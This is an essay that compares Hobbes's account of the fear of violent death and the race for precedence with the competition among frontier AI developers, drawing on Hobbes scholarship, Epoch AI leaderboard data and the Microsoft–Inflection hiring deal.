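# Fear of violent death and fear of falling behind in the competition to build frontier AI

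## What the fear of death does in Hobbes's argument

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) argued that people who live without a government strong enough to control them all are in a state of war, because any one of them can kill any other. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied this picture to the competition among the companies and countries that build the most capable AI systems. It is not obvious that the comparison fits, because a person who loses in Hobbes's war may well die, while a company that loses a technology race may sell itself to a rival, shrink, or go bankrupt and leave its engineers to find work elsewhere, and a state that loses one usually keeps its territory, army and laws. Whether the fear of falling behind, meaning the fear of having less capable AI than a rival, can replace the fear of violent death in Hobbes's argument depends on what the fear of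 death does there.

### From equality to war

Hobbes lived through the English Civil War and concluded that almost any government was better than another civil war. To show why, he asks in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) how people would live with no "common power to keep them all in awe", a condition readers usually call the state of nature.

Hobbes begins with equality, in a narrow sense. He admits that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but he thinks no one is ever out of reach, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. His earlier book *De Cive* had already defined equals as people who can do equal things to one another, and held that those who can do the greatest thing, namely kill, can do equal things. On this definition, people are equal however much they differ in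 talent, because human bodies are easy to break.

His case for equality of mind is weaker, and partly a joke. He says that prudence comes from experience, and that equal time gives everyone equal experience of the things they attend to. He also says that everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that contentment is the ordinary sign of a fair distribution. He leaves science out of the comparison, since few people have any. His next step relies on how people see themselves. Hardly anyone thinks himself so inferior that he ought to give way, so everyone has an equal hope of getting what he wants. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies.

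Hobbes then imagines someone who plants, sows, builds, or holds a good piece of land. Others will probably join forces to take it, and they may take his life or liberty along with his crops. A successful invader gains little security, because he then faces the same danger from the next group.

This leads to what Hobbes calls diffidence, meaning distrust, the expectation that others may attack. He says the most reasonable response is anticipation, which means mastering as many people as one can, by force or trickery, until one sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". Hobbes grants that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, while others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds". But the modest would not last long if they only defended themselves while the ambitious grew more powerful. A few conquerors are therefore enough to make moderate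 people behave much like them.

Hobbes names competition, diffidence and glory as the three "principal causes of quarrel". Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory, the concern for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, points out that this gives Hobbes more causes than he needs, and considers it a strength of the theory. Earlier writers had held that human beings were basically greedy, basically timid or basically proud. On Hobbes's account, conflict follows no matter which of them was right, and it comes faster in a mixed population, because the timid have more to fear when some of their neighbours are greedy or proud.

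In the last step, Hobbes defines war in a way that does not require any fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. War is likewise the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight and nobody has any assurance to the contrary. Much of the misery in his description of the natural condition comes from this uncertainty. Nobody farms, sails or builds, because nobody can count on keeping the result. Worst of all, Hobbes says, people live in "continual fear, and danger of violent death".

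One of Hobbes's examples bears directly on the comparison with AI. Even if individuals had never lived in a condition of war, he says, kings always have, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, in the "posture of gladiators". This does not produce the misery that individuals would suffer, he argues, because kings uphold their subjects' industry by staying ready for war. Hoekstra remarks that states in this natural condition need not even seek to escape it. So Hobbes had a case in which rivals live without a common power, always ready to fight, and the result is tolerable. Whatever makes war among individuals intolerable must therefore be mostly absent among kings, who are secure behind their frontiers.

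### Three uses of one fact

At three points in his argument, Hobbes relies on the fact that one person can easily kill another. It helps to consider these points separately, because a different kind of loss might play the same role at one but not at another.

The fear of death makes everyone a threat to everyone. If people could rob but never kill one another, a strong man could take back whatever he lost, and over time the weak would learn to give way. The result would be an unpleasant but fairly stable hierarchy. Killing prevents this, because a strong man who is killed cannot recover anything. In *De Cive* Hobbes concludes that victory cannot end the war, since the victor remains in so much danger that it would be a miracle if he died of old age. He makes an important exception in the same chapter, where he says that "sure and irresistible Power" confers a right to rule over those who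 cannot resist. So if people are not equal in their ability to kill one another, the war can end with one party's dominion.

The fear of death also makes striking first reasonable. Scholars have often explained this part of the argument with the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which each of two parties does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both held back than if both attacked. Hoekstra considers the standard objection that people who meet repeatedly can adopt tit-for-tat, a strategy of beginning peacefully and then copying whatever the other did last time. Cooperation could then grow without any government, contrary to Hobbes's argument. Hoekstra replies that this works only if the first encounters carry little risk. If a first encounter may be fatal, the two people may never meet again, and killing the other may make one's own future much safer.

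A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose two neighbours each earn 3 whenever both keep the peace and 1 whenever both fight, and that someone who surprises a peaceful neighbour earns 5 for that meeting. After each meeting, they meet again with probability *d*. If the victim always survives and fights at every later meeting, keeping the peace is at least as good as attacking when *d* is at least 1/2. Now suppose that a surprise attack kills with probability *k*, and that a killer earns 3 in peace at each later meeting. The minimum *d* rises to 1/(2 − *k*), because a dead victim cannot retaliate. It is 2/3 if half of all surprise attacks kill, and 1 if they all do, so keeping the peace is then worthwhile only if another meeting is certain. The calculation understates the problem, since it includes only the attacker's gains and leaves out the fear of being attacked.

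But the same vulnerability also gives everyone a motive for peace. At the end of chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists the passions that incline people to it: fear of death, desire for the things that make life comfortable, and hope of getting them by work. People can then work out terms by reason. The most basic is what Hobbes calls the first law of nature, which is to seek peace as far as one has any hope of it, and otherwise to use all the advantages of war. The next is to give up one's right to everything if others are willing to do the same, since a person who gave it up alone would "expose himself to prey". Hobbes's way out, in chapter 17, is for everyone to agree with everyone else to transfer their power to one person or assembly strong enough to enforce peace among them.

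In Hobbes's argument, the same fear can lead people to attack or to make peace, partly because he means foresight rather than panic. Critics had objected that frightened people would never form societies because they could not bear to look at each other. Hobbes replied in *De Cive* that by fear he meant "a certain foresight of future evill". People who lock their doors at night are afraid in this sense, and so is a strong army that asks for talks. People with this foresight have reason to attack when no common power exists to make agreement safe, and reason to agree when one does.

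Scholars have not settled how central fear is to the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* lists several competing readings. On one, people in the natural condition are shortsighted and neglect their long-term interest. On another, they are fully rational and caught in something like the prisoner's dilemma. On a third, the trouble comes from the proud and spiteful, and everyone else would live quietly without them. The passage on anticipation fits the second reading best, but it also draws on the third, since it requires at least a few people who enjoy conquest. If pride were the main cause of the conflict, a common danger would be a less dependable remedy, because pride often makes people ignore danger.

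### Why death and not some other loss

In *De Cive*, Hobbes calls death the chief of natural evils and says that a man avoids it by a natural impulse as strong as the one that makes a stone fall. People in the state of nature can also lose their land, their liberty and their good name. Hobbes offers no separate proof that death is worse than every other loss, but a reader could construct one from his remarks.

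Someone who loses a harvest can plant again, and a defeated man who survives can look for allies, but no one can recover from death. A single mistake about whom to trust can therefore matter more than a lifetime of good judgment, so a cautious person would rather be too suspicious than too trusting.

Nothing can compensate a person for his own death. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people who give up rights voluntarily do so for some good to themselves. A man can therefore sell his land or promise his obedience, but nobody can take him to have given up the right to resist those who come to kill him, because he would gain nothing by doing so. Hobbes says much the same of wounds and imprisonment, partly because a man who sees others come at him with violence cannot tell whether they mean to kill him. When death is not at stake, people can usually settle a dispute by agreeing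 on some compensation.

Hobbes holds in chapter 6 of *Leviathan* that people call good whatever they desire, and that they could never all desire the same thing. But nearly all of them need to be alive to get what they want, so people who share no goal can still share an aversion to death, which gives them a basis for agreement. Herbert (1994) adds in *Fear of Death* that fear extends further than desire, because a person can easily fear something he knows nothing about but cannot want it. Herbert takes the founding insight of Hobbes's political philosophy to be that people open to such fear can be governed.

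Hobbes claims that most people care about staying alive strongly enough for a theory of politics to rely on it. He knew that people do not always put survival first, and his own example of glory is men fighting over a smile. Hoekstra reads the whole argument this way, with premises that are true of people in general but not of every person.

Hobbes bases what he calls the right of nature on the fear of death. This right is each person's liberty to use his own power, as he thinks best, to preserve his life. Because each person also judges what his preservation requires, the right extends in practice to everything, "even to one another's body".

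### The developers of frontier AI

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is one of the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, attributes the dominant models of 2026 to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI "and a tiny handful" of others. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk's xAI are also frontier developers, and Chinese companies compete with all of them.

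The companies building frontier AI compete for customers and revenue, and also for the capital and engineers that the next model will need. Many also hope to be early in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and after it superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all domains. Governments compete too. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Donald Trump answered "Whoever wins AI wins" when a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down.

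The phrase "state of nature" appears in writing about AI, but it does not always refer to the developers. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies it to AI agents that pursue their own goals with nothing to restrain them, and proposes that such agents form a "Leviathan." The companies' situation resembles Hobbes's more in its structure than in the vocabulary used to describe it. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), uses the same model as Hobbes's interpreters. It reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The closest match to Hobbes's idea of anticipation is in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to AGI. Investors who face a large and uncertain loss normally do well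 to wait. According to the model, the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting, so developers go ahead even where a failure would be a catastrophe for all of them.

The other half of the resemblance is the lack of a common power. States lack one in much the sense Hobbes meant. Chatham House, a London policy institute, observes that most international institutions lack the enforcement mechanisms to constrain either the states or the companies that lead in AI. Companies within one country do share a common power. OpenAI and Anthropic both answer to American courts, and the police would protect either from an armed attack by the other, but no authority decides how fast each may go in the race to build AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating on safety even where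 cooperation would plainly help. People in Hobbes's account cannot rely on their agreements because they have no sovereign, whereas these companies have one and some reason to fear that it would punish them for agreeing.

At least some of the competitors say they would like to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the frontier labs to improve their models more slowly. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly endorsed the call, Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, doubts that the call is all it seems. Taken at face value, though, Amodei and those who endorsed his call are saying they would be at ease within modest bounds if the others would be too.

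The analogy depends on whether falling behind has the same three effects as the danger of death. First, it would have to make every developer a threat to every other, even to the leader. There is some reason to think it does, because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, as Schneier on Security noted in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Second, it would have to make haste reasonable even for a developer that would rather go slowly. *What If Anthropic Is Right*, an article in the technology press, calls a unilateral pause a surrender, because capital, engineers and customers would all go elsewhere. That is close to the position of Hobbes's man who lays down his right alone and becomes prey, although a developer that pauses may still be in business the next year. Third, falling behind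 would have to give all the rivals a motive for peace. This looks like the hardest condition to meet, because two rivals cannot both be ahead, whereas a whole population can escape violent death at the same time by keeping the peace.

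## Falling behind in Hobbes's own account

In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), eleven years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes closed his chapter on the passions by comparing human life to a race in which only one person can be in front. Writers on AI therefore did not have to add the fear of falling behind to his theory. How this fear relates to the fear of being killed is harder to say, because his texts support more than one answer.

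### The race

The runners in Hobbes's race have "no other goal, nor no other garland, but being foremost", so there is no finishing line and no prize to enjoy after the others stop. Hobbes describes about two dozen passions in terms of this race. A runner feels glory when he looks at those behind him and humility when he looks at those ahead. Trying to overtake the next runner is emulation, and bringing him down is envy. A runner who hurts himself by hurrying feels shame. Hobbes ends the list by saying that being continually passed is misery, continually passing the next runner ahead is felicity (his word for happiness), and "to forsake the course is to die".

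A runner can suffer this misery even when he is faster than he was last year, if the others have improved more. Likewise, an AI developer can have the best model it has ever built and still be behind. But Hobbes does not equate losing with dying, even in the passage where he emphasizes losing most. The miserable runner is still running, and Hobbes gives death a separate line, in which it comes from leaving the race.

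He also warns that the comparison "holdeth not in every point", and recommends it as a way to see and remember the passions he has just defined. He does not list the points where it fails, but some are easy to find. The race leaves out people's ability to kill one another, on which his argument about war depends. Some people also hardly run at all. In the next chapter Hobbes describes those who care mostly for food and ease, and who are less ambitious because their pleasures lie in the present while honour concerns the future. The comparison also makes happiness consist in passing the next runner, which is odd because the leader has nobody left to pass. The race is probably best taken as a memory aid with a good deal of truth in it.

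### Power as a lead over others

Hobbes gives the theory behind the race in the preceding chapter of the *Elements*, where he says that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another", because opposed powers cancel. If two equally strong men push on a door from opposite sides, it doesn't move. Only a surplus of strength on one side will move it. A man whose strength stays the same while his opponent's grows therefore loses power. Hobbes defines glory as the pleasure of thinking one's own power greater than a competitor's, whether or not the thought is well founded. His example of the worst case is the fly in the fable, which sits on the axle of a cart and admires the dust it thinks it is raising.

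In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a man's power as his present means to get some future good. This definition mentions no rival, but in the next sentence Hobbes compares people again, because he describes natural power as "eminence" of body or mind, and eminence means standing out from others. Riches, reputation and friends are powers too, as means of acquiring more power. Hobbes thinks science is only a small power, since only people who already have a good measure of it can recognise it.

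Hobbes treats a man's worth as a price: what others would give for the use of his power. An able general is worth a great deal when war is near and much less in peacetime. His own opinion of himself does not affect his worth, because the buyer sets the price. Someone can therefore lose worth without changing at all, if the buyers' needs change or they find somebody better.

Hobbes adds that power, like fame, grows as it goes, and he compares it to heavy bodies, which move faster the further they travel. If so, a small lead tends to become a large one, and someone slightly behind has reason to worry well before the gap looks dangerous.

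### When losing rank means losing safety

Hobbes's best-known sentence about ambition is in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, where he attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He explains that some people seek more power because they cannot otherwise secure what they already have, not because they hope for greater pleasure or cannot be content with moderate power. His example is kings, who first try to secure their power by laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have done so, some begin to want fame from new conquests, while others want ease or admiration.

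Combined with the idea that power is relative, this gives an argument that falling behind is dangerous. A farmer might have a sound wall and two friends who would help him in a fight. If his neighbour then acquires ten friends, the farmer still has everything he had before, but his wall no longer protects him. His two friends may also do better to join the neighbour, since Hobbes says in chapter 10 that a reputation for power attracts people who need protection. People in the state of nature can kill even the strongest by joining forces, so a man who loses his allies has lost most of his defence.

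This argument depends on three conditions. Somebody must be willing to attack once the farmer is weak, there must be no authority to stop the attack, and a stronger enemy must be able to overcome the farmer's defences. If a wall could hold off any number of attackers, the neighbour's ten friends would make no difference. Hobbes thinks all three conditions hold among individuals without a government. Where one of them fails, a person can fall far behind without being in danger.

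So a person may hate being overtaken because it hurts his pride, or because he thinks it is the first step towards being killed. One way to tell which is to ask what would relieve the fear. If someone could reliably guarantee his life and property, a man afraid of attack could stop worrying about his neighbour's ten friends, but a proud man would still mind being behind.

The *Elements* suggests another test. Hobbes says there that people kill those they hate to free themselves from fear, but that revenge aims at triumph, "which over the dead is not". He recalls the emperor Tiberius, who complained that a prisoner had escaped him by committing suicide. Someone who wants triumph needs the loser alive to admit defeat, whereas someone who wants safety is satisfied if the rival is dead or has been made harmless.

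In practice the two motives are hard to separate, because both lead people to arm themselves and to resent a rival's success. Insults make them even harder to separate. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a man who has been shown contempt tries to force a higher valuation from the person who showed it, by hurting him, and "from others, by the example". If he lets the insult pass, his neighbours may conclude that he is safe to rob. Bejan (2022), in *Hobbes against hate speech*, argues that Hobbes saw expressions of hatred and contempt as essential to making and unmaking social hierarchies. On that view an insult can lower a person's rank as well as hurt his feelings, and in a place without police his rank may help keep him alive.

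Hobbes nevertheless judged the motives differently. In *De Cive*, he allows people to pursue what they need for their own preservation with all their might, since nature compels them to. But a man who fights them for more than he needs is to blame for the war, because nothing compelled him to fight.

### Preferring death to dishonour

In chapter 3 of *De Cive*, Hobbes says that signs of hatred and contempt provoke fighting more than anything else, so much so that "most men would rather lose their lives" than suffer reproach. This is hard to reconcile with the view that he puts survival above everything. He even bases a law of nature on the point, forbidding people to show hatred or scorn for each other by deeds, words, facial expression or laughter.

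Hobbes makes similar points elsewhere. In the *Elements*, he says that an avenger wants his enemy to admit to having harmed himself by his own action, and that "many a man had rather die" than admit it. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, he discusses duels, which were honourable despite being illegal. He thinks many duellists have spoken rashly and fight because they fear disgrace. He expects duelling to continue until the law honours those who refuse a challenge and disgraces those who make one.

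These passages vary in strength. A duellist risks death but usually hopes to live. When Hobbes returns to contempt in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he says that most men will risk their lives rather than go without revenge. This is weaker than his claim in *De Cive* that they would rather lose their lives.

A passage in chapter 11 points the other way. Hobbes says that some vainglorious men base their opinion of themselves on flattery or one lucky success. They rush into quarrels and then retreat if they can, because an excuse can repair their honour but "no salve is sufficient" for a lost life. This reconciles some of the evidence, since people may well prefer death to dishonour while death is still far away. But Hobbes is describing men who have overestimated themselves, and he does not say that a man with good reason for his confidence would also retreat.

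### Four readings of Hobbes

Scholars have drawn different conclusions from this material. The classic defence of the fear of death is *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes*, by the political philosopher Leo Strauss (1996, first published in 1936). Strauss traces Hobbes's ideas to Hobbes's own knowledge of human nature rather than to tradition or to his science. He finds two basic forces in human nature, vanity, which is the root of evil, and the fear of violent death, which is the root of justice. On this reading, a vain man enjoys an imagined superiority until someone slights him. He fights to restore it, the fight becomes deadly, and the nearness of death makes him reasonable.

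Strauss can therefore accept that pride starts many quarrels, since his claim is mainly about what ends them. His best evidence is in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says that fear of death and wounds disposes people to obey a common power, while men who want military command prefer war because it is the only source of military honour. Hobbes also leaves glory off his list of the passions that incline people to peace. But Strauss's claim requires fear to be stronger than vanity when the two conflict, and the passage in *De Cive* on reproach suggests that in most people it is weaker.

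Gabriella Slomp's *The significance of glory in the political theory of Thomas Hobbes* (1990) gives the larger role to glory. It reconstructs Hobbes's politics as a model with a few assumptions common to the *Elements*, *De Cive* and *Leviathan*. Slomp argues that glory is the pivotal assumption, and that the model can produce both the state of war and the conditions for peace without an overriding concern for self-preservation. Glory in Hobbes's sense, the pleasure people take in their own superiority, is still compatible with wanting to live.

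The race is perhaps the best evidence for Slomp's reading, because Hobbes says outright that it has no goal except being foremost. But it comes from an early book. Slomp (1998) argues in *From genus to species* that Hobbes treated glory in his early works as the ultimate motive of most people, if not all, but in *Leviathan* made it one passion among others, without putting anything else in its central place. She thinks glory remains crucial to his explanation of conflict throughout. Even so, anyone who applies the race to AI developers is using an image from the period when Hobbes thought glory was most people's ultimate motive.

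Scholars also dispute whether glory needs a rival. Carmichael (2001), in a review of Slomp's book *Thomas Hobbes and the Political Philosophy of Glory*, accepts that glory is important but denies that it always means a desire for prestige and for power over others. In *De Cive* glory is having a good opinion of oneself, and in *Leviathan* it is imagining one's own power and ability. Two people can do either at once. If Carmichael is right, the staff of two AI companies could all take pride in what they had built without anyone having to come second.

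Arash Abizadeh also puts glory near the centre. In *Hobbes on the Causes of War* (2011), he argues that war comes mainly from disagreement, because touchy people see contempt in it, rather than from scarcity or a ruthless pursuit of survival. Chapter 10 of *Leviathan* supports him directly. Hobbes says there that to agree with someone's opinion is to honour him, and that to dissent is to dishonour him by accusing him of error, or of folly if the dissent covers many things. Chapter 13 lists "a different opinion" among the trifles over which people use violence.

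Abizadeh (2020), in *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, adds that in *Leviathan* Hobbes drops his earlier argument that war comes primarily from vainglorious people seeking domination. He also holds that Hobbes had by then moved away from the traditional idea that glory is inherently comparative, a view that agrees with Carmichael's objection.

According to Abizadeh, the sovereign's tasks include neutralising glory and magnifying the fear of death. This counts against the simplest version of the fear-of-death view, because a sovereign would hardly need to magnify a fear that already outweighed everything else. Hoekstra similarly thinks that Hobbes himself described the misery of the natural condition mainly to frighten people who already had a government into obeying it.

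S. A. Lloyd goes further and argues that some people cannot be frightened into obedience at all. In *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan*, Lloyd (1992) draws attention to what she calls transcendent interests, which override the fear of death. Her earlier dissertation, *Interpreting Hobbes's "Leviathan"*, argued that Hobbes fully recognised how often people care more about their duties to God, or the demands of morality, than about staying alive. Her evidence includes the long discussions of scripture that many modern readers skip. In chapter 38, for example, Hobbes says that a commonwealth cannot stand if anyone except the sovereign can offer greater rewards than life and threaten greater punishments than death. He would have no reason to warn of this if nothing could matter more to people than being killed.

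In the 3:16 AM interview *Decriminalising Hobbes*, Lloyd recalls a conversation with the philosopher Greg Kavka, who used Hobbes to work out a theory of nuclear deterrence. Kavka conceded that her reading of Hobbes was probably the historically correct one, but he thought his own was more interesting because it applied better to current events. Lloyd replies that this was before the attacks of September 2001. Similarly, which reading suits the AI race may depend on who is competing. A founder who believed he had a duty to humanity to build superintelligence first would be closer to Lloyd's zealots than to Strauss's frightened men, and a threat to his company, or even to his life, might not stop him.

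Strauss better explains why quarrels end, since the fear of death is the one strong passion that Hobbes regularly associates with peace. Slomp and Abizadeh better explain why quarrels begin. Lloyd's evidence shows that the fear of death can fail to bring peace even when the danger is real. People can therefore be in a Hobbesian quarrel without fighting for their lives, though fear remains part of the theory.

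### Why rank is a poor basis for peace

Competition among AI developers can therefore be Hobbesian even if nobody expects to be killed or ruined. Developers may be competing for revenue, which Hobbes would call gain, or for the reputation of being first, which he would call glory. *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* (2023) examines whether states can have passions, and the same question arises for companies, but here it is enough that their leaders and staff can. Hobbes says people fight over slights to their nation, their profession and their name as well as to themselves.

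What such a quarrel lacks is Hobbes's strongest reason for ending it, because peace can keep everyone alive but cannot put everyone first.

An invented example shows how much the danger of death affects whether someone accepts second place. Suppose that being first is worth 1 to him, being dead is worth 0, and being second is worth *b*, normally between 0 and 1. If he is second, he can fight for first. The fight kills him with probability *p*, and if he survives he has an even chance of coming out ahead. Fighting is then worth (1 − *p*)(1 + *b*)/2, so he does at least as well by accepting second place if *b* is at least (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). If the fight cannot kill him, this minimum is 1, and he settles only if second place is as good as first. If it kills one time in three, the minimum falls to 1/2. A man who would rather die than suffer reproach has a *b* below 0, and no risk of death will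 make him settle. The example leaves out other losses from fighting, such as money, which would also favour a settlement.

Hobbes has remedies for contests of this kind, but a competitor who wants to be first would find them hard to accept. One of his laws of nature in *De Cive* requires everyone to treat everyone else as an equal, even if people are unequal, because they would otherwise fight over who should rule. A person who obeys this law gives up what he was competing for. For goods that people can neither divide nor share, Hobbes proposes taking turns or drawing lots. AI developers would find it hard to take turns at the lead if power grows in the way he describes, since whoever went first might be too far ahead to give it up.

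Some quarrels over glory are easier to settle. In *The Natural Laws of Good Manners*, Mark (2018) distinguishes two ways glory causes conflict in Hobbes: rivalry for recognition and violent sensitivity to insult. Most interpreters have treated the second as a form of the first. If the two are distinct, good manners can deal with insults, because everyone can refrain from them at the same time. The heads of rival labs could stop disparaging one another without any of them falling behind. Competition for gain also leaves room for bargaining, since rivals can divide revenue but not first place.

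Many people in the industry would deny that they are racing for money or reputation, and would say that a developer that falls behind will not survive. They would be claiming the excuse Hobbes gave people who fight for what they need to preserve themselves. Whether the excuse applies depends on what a company loses when a rival overtakes it.

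## What an AI company loses when it falls behind

A company has no body to keep alive, so anyone who claims Hobbes's excuse of self-preservation on its behalf has to say who would suffer if it lost, and how badly. The harm may differ for staff, investors, lenders and founders, and several of these groups may benefit from a defeat.

### A person made by law

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes distinguishes natural persons, whose words and actions are their own, from artificial persons, who speak and act for someone else. A crowd becomes one person when each member agrees to be represented by the same man or assembly. The crowd is one person only because its representative is one. Hobbes adds that even a hospital or a bridge can have a representative with authority to maintain it. Since these things cannot grant authority themselves, their owners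 or governors must grant it, which they can do only under a government.

Chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, applies this to what Hobbes calls systems, which are groups of people joined in one interest or business. Only a commonwealth is subject to nobody. A company of merchants is subordinate to a sovereign, whose letters and laws limit what the company's representative may do. If he exceeds those limits, the act is his own and not the company's. A modern AI company fits this description fairly well, since it has a charter, directors who act for it, and a government that can restrain them.

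Hobbes also considers how a sovereign might punish such a body. The sovereign can fine it, if it has common funds, or dissolve it, which Hobbes calls "capital" for "artificial and fictitious bodies". In that sense, a company can suffer the death penalty. But in the same passage Hobbes says that nature has exempted these bodies from corporal penalties, and that members who did not vote for the crime are innocent; those members outlive the body. He also mentions bodies that end because their business is over. A monarch may summon deputies from the towns to advise him, and the assembly dissolves, without harm to anyone, when he has nothing more to put to them.

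The end of a company therefore lacks most of what made death so important to Hobbes. A company's people can start another one, and its owners can accept money for it. A company also has no right of nature in Hobbes's strict sense, because it has no life to preserve.

Hobbes's merchants form a company for gain. Few can fill a ship alone, so they join together, and they incorporate to become the only buyers and sellers in their trade. AI developers also pool money because hardly anyone could pay for a frontier model alone. If gain were their only purpose, those who fell behind would lose something replaceable.

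### Carrying on behind the leader

Many companies that fall behind carry on, and some catch up. How much they lose by falling behind depends partly on how long leads last. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks models by its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from more than 50 benchmark tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

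Epoch AI tracks which model leads, and a company's new model can overtake its old one, so The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* is misleading when it describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a combined 194 days, from September 2024 to March 2025. Judging by Epoch AI's scores and release dates, OpenAI also held first place for nearly all of the year from June 2025 to June 2026. Google DeepMind took it with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and lost it 23 days later. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

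So first place passes from one company to another much less often than every seven weeks, which makes the survival of the others more impressive. On the same scores, no Anthropic model was in first place between September 2024 and June 2026. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue has reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year, and credits coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task of many steps by itself. A customer who wants help with programming has little reason to care which model has the best average over 50 tests. Anthropic was also close behind at the end of the period, when its Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29.

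Other companies have been further behind. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama 4 models. It scored 154.57 on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly what the leading model had scored four months earlier. The best model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.91, though the two scores' margins of error overlap. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, from the same month, scored slightly lower than GPT-5 had in August 2025, which put xAI more than eight months behind. Mistral AI in France has released models since 2023 but has never led the index. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average and 14 months at worst.

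While a company that has fallen behind keeps operating, its staff have jobs, its lenders can expect repayment, and its founders are still in charge. Its investors' shares may be worth less than they had hoped. The main loss is the money spent on models that customers no longer prefer.

A company in this position also has to watch the competitors behind it, including developers that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anybody with enough computing power can run them. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It measured the lag for each day by taking the best open model then available and finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch AI's earlier estimate,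 for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The lag may well be longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for reasoning about the assembly of IKEA furniture. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, gives a range of three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It adds that such comparisons are incomplete,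 because they test models without the software tools that developers train them to use.

On any of these figures, a company that falls half a year behind can probably still reach today's frontier eventually, since others with less money have done so. But by then it may be trying to sell something its competitors give away. Cloutier and colleagues say that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can already do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

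### Losing the staff and keeping the company

Nadella (2024), the head of Microsoft, told employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* that there was "no franchise value in our industry". He apparently meant that past success would not protect even Microsoft. He announced in the same message that he had hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, a smaller competitor.

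A company can evidently lose this contest even with a fairly good model, as Inflection did. Inflection had started in March 2022, and its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a sympathetic companion. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that Pi was broadly comparable to many of its competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. But the CMA also found that few people used Pi, that Inflection had not managed to increase or sustain its user numbers as many competitors had, and that those competitors could easily copy any feature that proved popular.

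Microsoft offered jobs to almost all of Inflection's team rather than buying the company. It told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark because it already had its own product, Copilot. Alongside the job offers, Microsoft made four agreements. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It enlarged an existing line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It also agreed to lend some of Inflection's former engineers back to the company for technical support during a transition.

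The staff did well. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) says that most of the 70 employees moved to Microsoft, and the CMA notes that AI developers attract skilled people with large pay packages. Mustafa Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. They gave up their own company but could keep working on consumer AI with far more money. Inflection kept its latest model, Inflection-2.5, because the licence was not exclusive.

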